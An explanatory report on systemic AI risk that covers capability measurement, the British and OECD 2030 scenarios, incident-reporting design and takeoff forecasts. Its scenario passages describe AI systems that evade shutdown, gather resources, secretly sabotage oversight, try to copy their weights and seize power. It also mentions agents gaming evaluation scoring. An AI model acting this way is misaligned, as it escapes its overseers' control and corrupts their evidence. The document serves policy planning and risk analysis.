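# Rapid AI development and systemic risk: scenarios, monitoring, incident reporting and coordination

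## What systemic risk means and why the pace of AI matters

Systemic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that harm from AI systems spreads across a society, a market or a network instead of staying with the person or company where it began. A fault that makes a chatbot give one user bad medical advice causes ordinary harm, but the same fault could cause systemic harm in a model that thousands of clinics rely on. Much of the worry among governments, AI companies and researchers is about speed, because AI systems improve faster than legislatures write laws. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Act did not enter into force until August 2024.

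A few terms recur in this subject. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. For example, an agent given a bug to fix reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test policies rather than to predict the future. A near miss is an event that caused no reportable harm but easily could have, such as when an agent tries to delete a company's database and fails only because it lacks a password.

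### Three senses of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act legally defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its effects must be able to spread at scale through the companies that build products on the model and the people who use them. The wording matters because developers of models with high-impact capabilities have extra legal duties.

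*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) uses "systemic risk" in a narrower sense. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means that someone sets out to do harm with AI, and a malfunction means that the system fails or operates outside its intended limits. Systemic risks, as the legal blog Inside Privacy paraphrases them, are the broader harms to society that come from widespread deployment. A summary by IISD, a sustainable development think tank, gives effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as the examples. Under this scheme, cyberattacks are malicious use and loss of control over an AI system is a malfunction, however far the damage spreads.

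Financial regulators have long used the term "systemic risk" to mean the risk that a whole system fails through the links between its parts. For example, one bank's failure to pay its creditors can leave them unable to pay theirs, or many firms can fail together because they all depend on the same supplier. Even a mediocre AI model could cause such a failure if enough banks used it for the same decision.

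A hypothetical case shows how much the three senses of systemic risk differ. Suppose criminals use a frontier model to break into a payments company, and shops in several countries cannot take cards for a week. A European official would probably see a systemic risk, because the model's hacking ability made the attack possible and the harm spread widely. Bengio and colleagues would classify it as malicious use. A financial regulator would want to know how many banks depended on the company, and might care little whether the attackers had used AI. The cases below use all three senses, specifying which one is meant where the difference matters.

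### How the time horizon works

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the pace of AI with the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The calculation, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, starts with people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on tasks that a computer can mark automatically. For most tasks it then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. An AI agent tries each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cases in which the agent gamed the scoring. Finally METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that converts human time into the agent's predicted chance of success:

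P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Take a made-up agent with an h of four hours and a β of 1. Its chance of success is 73% on a two-hour task and 27% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 80%, is only about an hour and a half.

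The hours in an eight-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent does not have an even chance on every eight-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

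METR's latest figures come from a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, which also warns that measuring them is becoming more difficult. It focuses on abilities that bear on AI R&D automation, the share of AI research and development that AI systems do themselves. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main numbers from the news outlet The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year.

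### How far to trust it

METR cautions that these numbers are highly uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer. In a note two months later, METR (2026) estimated that the error from the choice of tasks is often a factor of two in either direction. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves would also cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% or raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that the human times for them are mostly estimates, so the working-week figure is less well supported than the older, shorter horizons.

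Outside reanalyses suggest that METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 up or down. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the doubling time.

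Equal doublings of the time horizon also do not always represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time tasks take humans. The fitted line was nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for the systems. Elsewhere it was close to straight. Going from three minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The finding is a reason to discount some of the earlier progress more than recent progress, at least up to the length of the tasks in that data.

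The more serious doubt is how well the tasks represent real work, since they are self-contained and most jobs are not. METR compares its two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. For the November update, METR tested this with a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal also reports some progress on the design task, where METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and every model from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

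Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the time horizon on that work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Those multiples call for caution because Naam compares the companies' data with horizons inferred from a different index, not with METR's own measurements of the same models. Some of the tasks that staff give a model may also be impossible for anyone, which would lower the real-world figure. The direction of the gap is much harder to dispute, since OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

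### The Epoch Capabilities Index

That different index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, so Epoch uses the models tested on several to estimate how hard each benchmark is, and scores every model accordingly. The scale has no natural unit. According to Globaia, which charts the data, Epoch sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and a score has meaning only in comparison with another model's. Those two models came out in June 2024 and August 2025. Epoch also recalculates the whole index as new models and tests are added, which can change old scores by a few points.

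To find the trend, Epoch draws a straight line through the models that set a record on release. For older models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the line rises by 6 points a year. For reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A straight line on Epoch's scale does not contradict METR's exponential curve, because the two scales measure different things and Epoch's is arbitrary.

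Epoch fitted that line to data from 1 September 2026. Extended to mid-November, it gives a score of 168 for the next record-setting model, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. The newest record in the data, a score of about 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, was within a point of the line. A single score above the interval would suggest a faster pace but not prove it, since roughly one record model in twenty would score that high by chance even if the old trend held. Naam's complaint also applies to the index, because benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark.

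### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers thus see fast growth in test results but cannot be sure how much of it carries over to real use. Bengio and colleagues describe their position as an evidence dilemma, because AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts on thin evidence may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Waiting is risky because, if the task length in METR's figures kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in the two years that a quick legislature might need to pass a law and bring it into force. Naam's figures suggest the opposite risk, that a law written for the benchmark numbers could target abilities that models do not yet have in ordinary work.

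Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the Safety Report series. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. An advisory panel has one representative each from 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and the EU, but the experts had full discretion over the content. They make no specific policy recommendations. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026*, describes their task as bringing together the scientific evidence that policymakers need. Governments that cannot agree on a law can still share an account of the facts and decide for themselves whether to act or wait.

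That account goes out of date quickly. When the report came out on 3 February 2026, the highest score on Epoch's index was about 155. Four months later it was about 162, a rise equal to more than a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the experts as calling the overall trajectory "deeply uncertain". They thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

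Three kinds of measure could ease the dilemma by producing evidence sooner or shortening the time between evidence and action. Monitoring tracks what AI systems can do and how people use them, so that governments and developers notice a dangerous change while they can still respond. Incident reporting schemes require or encourage companies to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, so that the authority can limit the damage and others can avoid the same failure. Coordination lets regulators in different countries and industries share what they know and act together, so that harms that cross borders or industries do not go unaddressed.

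## The British and OECD scenarios for 2030

Governments can prepare for fast AI progress before they agree on how likely it is. One way is to write several scenarios, test a policy against each and fix the weaknesses that turn up. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published the British government's current set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. It worked with the technology department and the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government. An earlier set dates from 2023, but GO-Science did not publish it until April 2025. The OECD's scenarios, published in February 2026, cover only how capable AI might become, while the British ones also cover jobs, security and relations between countries.

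### Building the scenarios

For the 2023 set, GO-Science and more than 70 experts settled on five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter greatly to the future of AI and that nobody can forecast well: capability, ownership and access, safety, how widely people use AI, and geopolitics. They described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. They then used morphological analysis, which involves checking every outcome against every other, to remove the inconsistent combinations, leaving 13. The experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, and GO-Science wrote each one up as a story.

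The experts chose the scenarios for variety, so readers cannot infer how likely a feature is from the number of scenarios that include it. For example, unemployment reaches recession levels in two of the five current scenarios, but that does not mean the chance of this happening is 40%.

The 2026 update keeps the method and most of the uncertainties. After comments from peer reviewers, GO-Science separated the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use it, bringing the number of uncertainties to six. It now scores each from 1 to 5, with the ends of the scale marking the limits of what is plausible by 2030. Even a 1 for capability means AI substantially more capable than the systems of mid-2026, and a 1 for adoption means widespread use. The office rewrote every scenario and added one with new themes, Augmented Growth, to better balance risks and opportunities. The scores allow 15,625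 combinations, so the five scenarios are only a small sample of possible futures.

### Four of the five futures

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
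| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A higher score is not always better. A 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a 5 for labour displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 as developers run short of compute and specialised data and reach the limits of current designs. AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and other open-ended work. Employers give AI little autonomy, and job losses are mostly in junior and routine roles. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with closed ones. Chinese systems are the default outside the US and Europe. Cheap access helps small businesses, but also criminals and hostile states, which run cyber campaigns lasting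 weeks. Operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a level of capability, with AI that matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and completes work that could take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of compute keep people involved in most decisions, and unemployment stays stable. Allied countries have adopted common safety standards in response to dangerous incidents. In Transformation Economy, two US companies hold nearly the whole market, and most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of the workers they replace find new jobs, and the resulting fall in consumer spending cancels almost all the growth that AI should have brought to Britain. The comparison is useful to ministers because the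 differences come from institutions and markets, which policy can influence, rather than from the technology.

### Take-Off

In this scenario, the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, because AI has automated AI research and each advance speeds up the next. The leading US companies have joined a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems. Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months after the US government does, and the public waits several months more. China has nationalised its AI sector and is close behind.

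The leading system picked up goals during training that make it resist human control, and its operators are unaware of this. An arms race pushes them to dismiss safety concerns and let it run critical systems. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to an outside server. Yet each incident looks isolated or spurious, each fix seems to work, and the system's reasoning is too opaque for anyone to check. People still sign off on the big decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

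Economic growth returns to the levels of the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels. Most of the gains go to people who own assets. States behave more recklessly because even a small lead in AI could leave a rival defenceless against cyberattack. Automated decisions also raise the risk that a mistake starts a conflict. In the worst outcome GO-Science considers for the 2030s, the system uses cyber or scientific capabilities to keep or gain power and becomes a threat to human existence.

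Take-Off combines several problems that could occur separately. It is the only scenario with a capability score above 3, and its security score is 1. If a policy fails in this scenario, a department cannot tell whether the cause is the speed of progress or the loss of control. A scenario with equally rapid progress but controllable AI would help to separate the two causes.

### Findings and omissions

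Some of GO-Science's findings hold in every scenario. AI becomes more capable even if progress slows, office work changes even where few people lose their jobs, and countries keep competing. The most serious finding is that AI could cause severe and potentially existential harm without government intervention. AI-enabled cyberattacks or systems outside human control could do great damage even without dramatic advances in capability. AI could also bring large benefits, including faster science, better public services and most of Britain's future productivity growth.

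The office does not set out to estimate how likely its five scenarios are, but one of its findings implies that Open Frontier is less likely than others. It expects a few large companies to continue dominating frontier AI towards 2030, and Open Frontier describes the opposite.

GO-Science also leaves out any new action by the UK government, since a scenario that already included a policy's benefits would be no use for testing it. Here too the exclusion is incomplete, because the allies that agree on safety standards in Augmented Growth include the Five Eyes countries, one of which is Britain.

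The most important limitation that the office lists is probably that the scenarios generally treat more capable AI as more widely used. Law, cost or public distrust could keep even very capable systems out of most workplaces, and fewer people would then lose their jobs than the scores imply. Shortages of energy and compute could also hold AI back in more futures than the scenarios show. Loneliness, inequality and education have no scales of their own, so teams working on those subjects have to add the detail themselves.

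### The OECD's four trajectories

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) consider how capable the best AI systems could be by mid-2030. This working paper does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. The team reviewed the research, interviewed nine AI and robotics experts and had a larger OECD expert group review the results. They describe each scenario using nine OECD indicators, such as language, problem solving and robotic intelligence, scored on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

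They also extrapolate the 50% time horizon. For software they start from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months.

| Scenario | Assumption about doublings | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Indicator scores in 2030 | What AI still needs from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more, then a plateau | 4 hours | 2–3 | Detailed prompts, context and checking |
| Progress slows | Each takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 2–4 | Well-defined tasks and review of important decisions |
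| Progress continues | One every seven months | 24 days | 3–4 | Goals and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Each comes 10% faster than the last | Over a month | 4–5 | Collaboration where necessary |

Each day in the table stands for 24 hours of work. Eight doublings at seven months each take 56 months and turn 137 minutes into about 35,000, which equals 24 days only at 24 hours a day. The "2 days" under slower progress therefore means about 48 hours, or six eight-hour working days, and the 24 days come to more than 14 working weeks.

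In the curve for accelerating progress, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes seven months, the next takes 6.3 and the one after that about 5.7. The total never exceeds 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months, so the formula produces infinitely long tasks in under six years. Hobbs and colleagues stop the curve at one-month tasks, because they think the measure breaks down beyond that, and call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". If the figure were 30%, the scenario would arrive in 2027. With 3% it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037.

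Results also differ greatly between kinds of work. For tasks that involve operating a computer, the starting length was under two minutes, with a doubling time of four months. The projected length is three minutes if progress stalls, three hours if it slows and more than a month if it continues. For autonomous driving, the length doubled only every 20 months.

The extrapolations were one of several inputs, and each scenario also has a precedent in another technology. Passenger aircraft got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Discoveries of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, when researchers had already found the easy ones. Computer chips, by contrast, doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell at an accelerating rate as new methods arrived.

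Which precedent fits AI depends partly on resources. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that developers could keep increasing training compute at the current rate until about 2030, when electricity supply would begin to limit them. The fit also depends on how far models' skills carry over from one kind of work to another. Developers train models to reason using problems whose answers a computer can check, and the gains may not extend to other work.

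The nine experts' expectations for 2030 matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some considered superintelligence possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even in several decades. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four scenarios, and gave no probabilities.

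The British scenarios don't include a stall in AI progress, as one of the OECD's does, but their three levels of capability roughly match the other three OECD trajectories. This agreement is weaker support than it would be if the projects were independent, because they drew on some of the same people. GO-Science names Hamish Hobbs among its outside experts, and for the OECD, Hobbs and colleagues interviewed a researcher from the AI Security Institute, which helped to write the British scenarios.

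### What 2026 has overtaken

The OECD's evidence ends in October 2025, and part of it was out of date on publication. In the OECD's stall scenario, the length of software tasks that AI can complete levels off at four hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the longest measured time horizon in mid-January 2026 at about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level than the OECD described.

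Faisal reported that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. That is close to the level the OECD's slower-progress scenario reaches in mid-2030, more than three years later. It is also above the faster-progress curves, which start from GPT-5's 137 minutes. Fifteen months after GPT-5, steady doublings would give about 10 hours and accelerating ones about 11.

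The comparison is rough, because the November figure is less certain than the older ones, but even a figure half as large would be well above every OECD curve. The comparison does not show that the accelerating scenario has begun, because that scenario requires human-level scores on seven of the nine indicators, and software tasks test only some of those abilities. Fithian's finding that equal multiples of task length are not always equally hard is another reason not to extend any of these curves very far.

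Hobbs and colleagues wrote that AI agents often went off track or lost sight of the goal on longer tasks, and in the stall scenario this still limits them in 2030. That assumption no longer holds for software, where agents have completed week-long tasks. Their doubt about whether skills carry over to other kinds of work has held up better. According to Newsroom America, developers have made rapid gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. This is consistent with the models' weak results on METR's judgement tasks.

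GO-Science had later evidence but did not use it consistently. In its introduction, the time horizon rises from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling every three months, but an annex gives the doubling time as about seven months. The 12-hour measurement is very uncertain (Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours), but even the low end implies a doubling time of less than four months. If the time horizon for software tasks kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass a working month in mid-2027. In the British scenarios for continued progress, AI does month-long work by 2030, but does it reliably and across many professions.

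### Testing a reporting rule

GO-Science recommends three ways to use the scenarios. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They can also test a plan against shocks, such as safety checks that fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in all its uses. In a stress test, they consider a policy in every scenario and ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now.

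Suppose Britain required developers of frontier models to report serious incidents to a regulator within 15 days of learning of them. The following illustrative stress test of this rule is based on the five scenarios, but GO-Science did not carry it out.

The rule works well in Slow Burn. Agents delete documents or are hijacked, but the damage is limited, and 15 days is soon enough for other companies to learn from a case. The regulator's main problem would be too many trivial reports, which a clear definition of "serious" could prevent.

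In the Open Frontier scenario, requiring only developers to report incidents would not be enough. Once others have downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards, the developer cannot see what they do with it. The developer may also be a Chinese company that a British regulator cannot compel to report. Businesses that host or deploy the model would learn of an incident first, so they would need a duty to report too. The 15-day reporting deadline is also too long when a rogue system is already gathering resources and evading shutdown.

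Augmented Growth offers the best conditions for incident reporting. Allied regulators already share safety standards, so they could agree on one reporting form and pool the reports, though they would struggle to confirm that developers elsewhere report honestly. In Transformation Economy, the regulator has only two dominant companies to watch, but both are American and Britain has little leverage over them. Firms have also built AI into payment systems, where an attack could do most of its harm within hours, so a brief notice on the first day would be more useful than a full account two weeks later.

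In Take-Off the rule fails even if every developer obeys it, because developers can report only what they notice. The regulator would receive a few reports of strange faults that had apparently been fixed. The US partnership would use the most capable systems internally for months before anyone in Britain could use them. To have a chance of catching the problem, the rule would have to cover near misses and systems that developers use internally. It would probably also need inspectors who could search developers' records for links between incidents. Inspectors would cost far more than a reporting form, and Britain could send them only with American consent.

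A short first notice would therefore improve the rule in Open Frontier, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and add little burden in the other two. The 15-day deadline matters less than who has to report and how much they can see.

### Choosing without probabilities

The main objection to scenarios of this kind is that they cannot rank policies without probabilities. If inspectors cost one unit in every scenario, prevent 20 units of harm in Take-Off and achieve nothing in the others, they are worth the money only when the chance of Take-Off is above 5%. The five scenarios do not help a minister judge whether it is.

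GO-Science answers that AI involves deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data or calculation cannot resolve it. It therefore advises officials to look for actions that hold up in many futures and to revise those that do not. This approach works for the short first notice, which takes little effort and helps in most scenarios. It does not settle whether to pay for the inspectors, because either choice implies a judgement about whether Take-Off is likely enough to justify the expense, even if the minister never states a probability.

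In January 2026 Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Seven weeks later Cotra, who had by then joined METR, thought the forecast much too conservative, and by November the working-week figure was near the top of that range. A specialist had misjudged the pace, which supports the case for planning across several futures. But Cotra could see and correct the error because the forecast had numbers in it, and nobody can score Slow Burn or Take-Off in the same way.

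Departments judge how likely the scenarios are anyway. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios, it treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It therefore gave the two slower futures no weight in its tests. A rough probability for each scenario would have made that choice easier to question.

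The department examined what the three futures would mean for patients, staff and social care, and used interviews with clinicians, regulators and AI experts to sharpen the scenarios. GO-Science's case study describes this process in detail but does not name a policy that the department changed as a result. GO-Science also reports that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, which is evidence of demand for the scenarios but not of any effect on decisions.

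## Forecasts of AI speeding up AI research, and how they are tested

The British Take-Off scenario depends on AI automating the research that improves AI. The best-known attempt to forecast the timing and speed of that process is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group has published the numbers behind the story, graded it against events and changed its dates several times, so outsiders can check this forecast in a way they cannot check Take-Off.

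### From automated coding to superintelligence

OpenBrain focuses on models that speed up its own research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 speeds up algorithmic progress by 50%. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability out of the same compute, for example through better training methods. By January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace. It is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste, the judgement of what is worth studying next, only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at the company.

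AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates coding in March 2027 with a model called Agent-3. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because coding is only part of what takes time in research. OpenBrain then uses the copies to build training exercises for the skills Agent-3 lacks, especially research taste. By September, its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's algorithmic progress every week, leading to superintelligence in December.

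The speeds come from *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) that assumes a superhuman coder exists in March 2027. They define this as AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top coder and uses so little compute that 5% of the company's total can run 30 agents for every human researcher.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast (80% interval) | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
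|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 5× | 15% chance of none, otherwise about 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25× | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250× | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000× | n/a |

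The dates come from the last two columns. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that people working without AI on fixed hardware would need 19 years to get from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one. In their forecast, AI speeds up the work 25-fold at the start of that step and 250-fold at the end, which shortens the 19 years to about four months.

The whole forecast therefore depends on the 19-year estimate, for which the forecasters' 80% interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years. For the final step, the interval runs from 2.4 to a million years. They acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. The story's monthly chapters are written with a confidence that hides this uncertainty. The interval for superintelligence, which extends past 2100, better reflects what they believed.

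Forecasts of the step from AI coder to AI researcher also depend on a judgement about how hard research taste is to train. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 55% chance that the first superhuman coder lacks some research skills only because nobody has built the right training exercises. They give a 30% chance that the gap is a scientific problem, such as learning from far less data, and a 15% chance that there is hardly any gap. Tests can show whether a program works, but the value of a research idea may take months to become clear. If this difference makes research much harder to train, companies could automate coding years before they automate research.

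### A simple model of the feedback

Whether automated research accelerates or fades depends on a race between two effects. Better AI supplies more research effort, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Let S be all the research effort so far and A the level of the software:

A = S^r, with S growing at a rate proportional to A

The exponent r measures the returns to research. Each time accumulated effort (S) doubles, the software (A) doubles r times. A doubles when S grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), and effort then arrives twice as fast. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before.

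Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next two take 8.5 and 6 months. If r is 0.7, they take 16.2 and 21.7 months, so progress continues but slows. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. When r is above 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, which is 41 months for r = 2. At that point the formula gives infinitely good software, much as the OECD's accelerating curve gave infinitely long tasks. But r would have to fall as the software approached physical limits.

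The model assumes that AI does all the research and that the stock of hardware is fixed, but neither is true today. While people still do much of the research, total research effort grows less than proportionally as software improves, so r can be above 1 without runaway progress. Developers also keep buying chips, so progress can be fast even if r is low.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records of effort and improvement. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for frontier AI, with a central value of 1.2. If one doubling takes 12 months, an r of 1.2 means the next two take 10.7 and 9.5 months, a mild acceleration. With an r of 0.4, the next doubling takes almost three years, and with an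 r of 3.6 it takes about seven months. These estimates are based on decades when people did the research and their compute grew almost every year, so they may not apply to AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips.

### The dispute over compute for experiments

The usual objection to a rapid take-off is that researchers learn from experiments, which need chips, so a million brilliant AI researchers would spend their time waiting for the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly accept this. They estimate that a superhuman coder would speed up the coding in a research project about 100-fold but the research as a whole only fivefold.

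Even a fivefold speedup needs justification, because if coding took up half of a project's time and nothing else changed, making it 100 times faster would not quite double the pace. They argue in part that companies would reorganise. Teams now run several projects at once, even though some are less promising, so that one can use the chips while code is being written for another. If code could be written instantly, more of the chips could go to the best idea.

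Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives a broader reply in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He argues that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and that about half of the gains from AI scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms. This does not show how fast algorithms would improve without more chips, because the compute available for experiments grew over the same years. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to test whether research labour can substitute for compute. They found that it readily could in one version of their analysis, but hardly could in another that allowed for experiments having to grow with the size of frontier models.

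The disagreement has practical consequences because companies use such estimates to judge how close they are to danger. Anthropic surveyed its staff in April 2026, and on average they put their productivity with its Mythos Preview model at about four times what it would be without AI. The company estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that a fivefold acceleration of labour would be enough, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eightfold. The staff's answers are no cause for alarm under Anthropic's estimate, but under Redwood's they would mean that the pace of AI progress had already nearly doubled or, more plausibly, that the staff overestimated how much AI helps them.

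### Changing dates

Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Newspapers often reported it as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. The story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, but by publication his median was a year later and Lifland's was later still. In the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), 2027 was one of the most likely single years for a superhuman coder to arrive, which is compatible with a more than 50% chance that it arrives later.

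The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives both men's medians for AGI, meaning here AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
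| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

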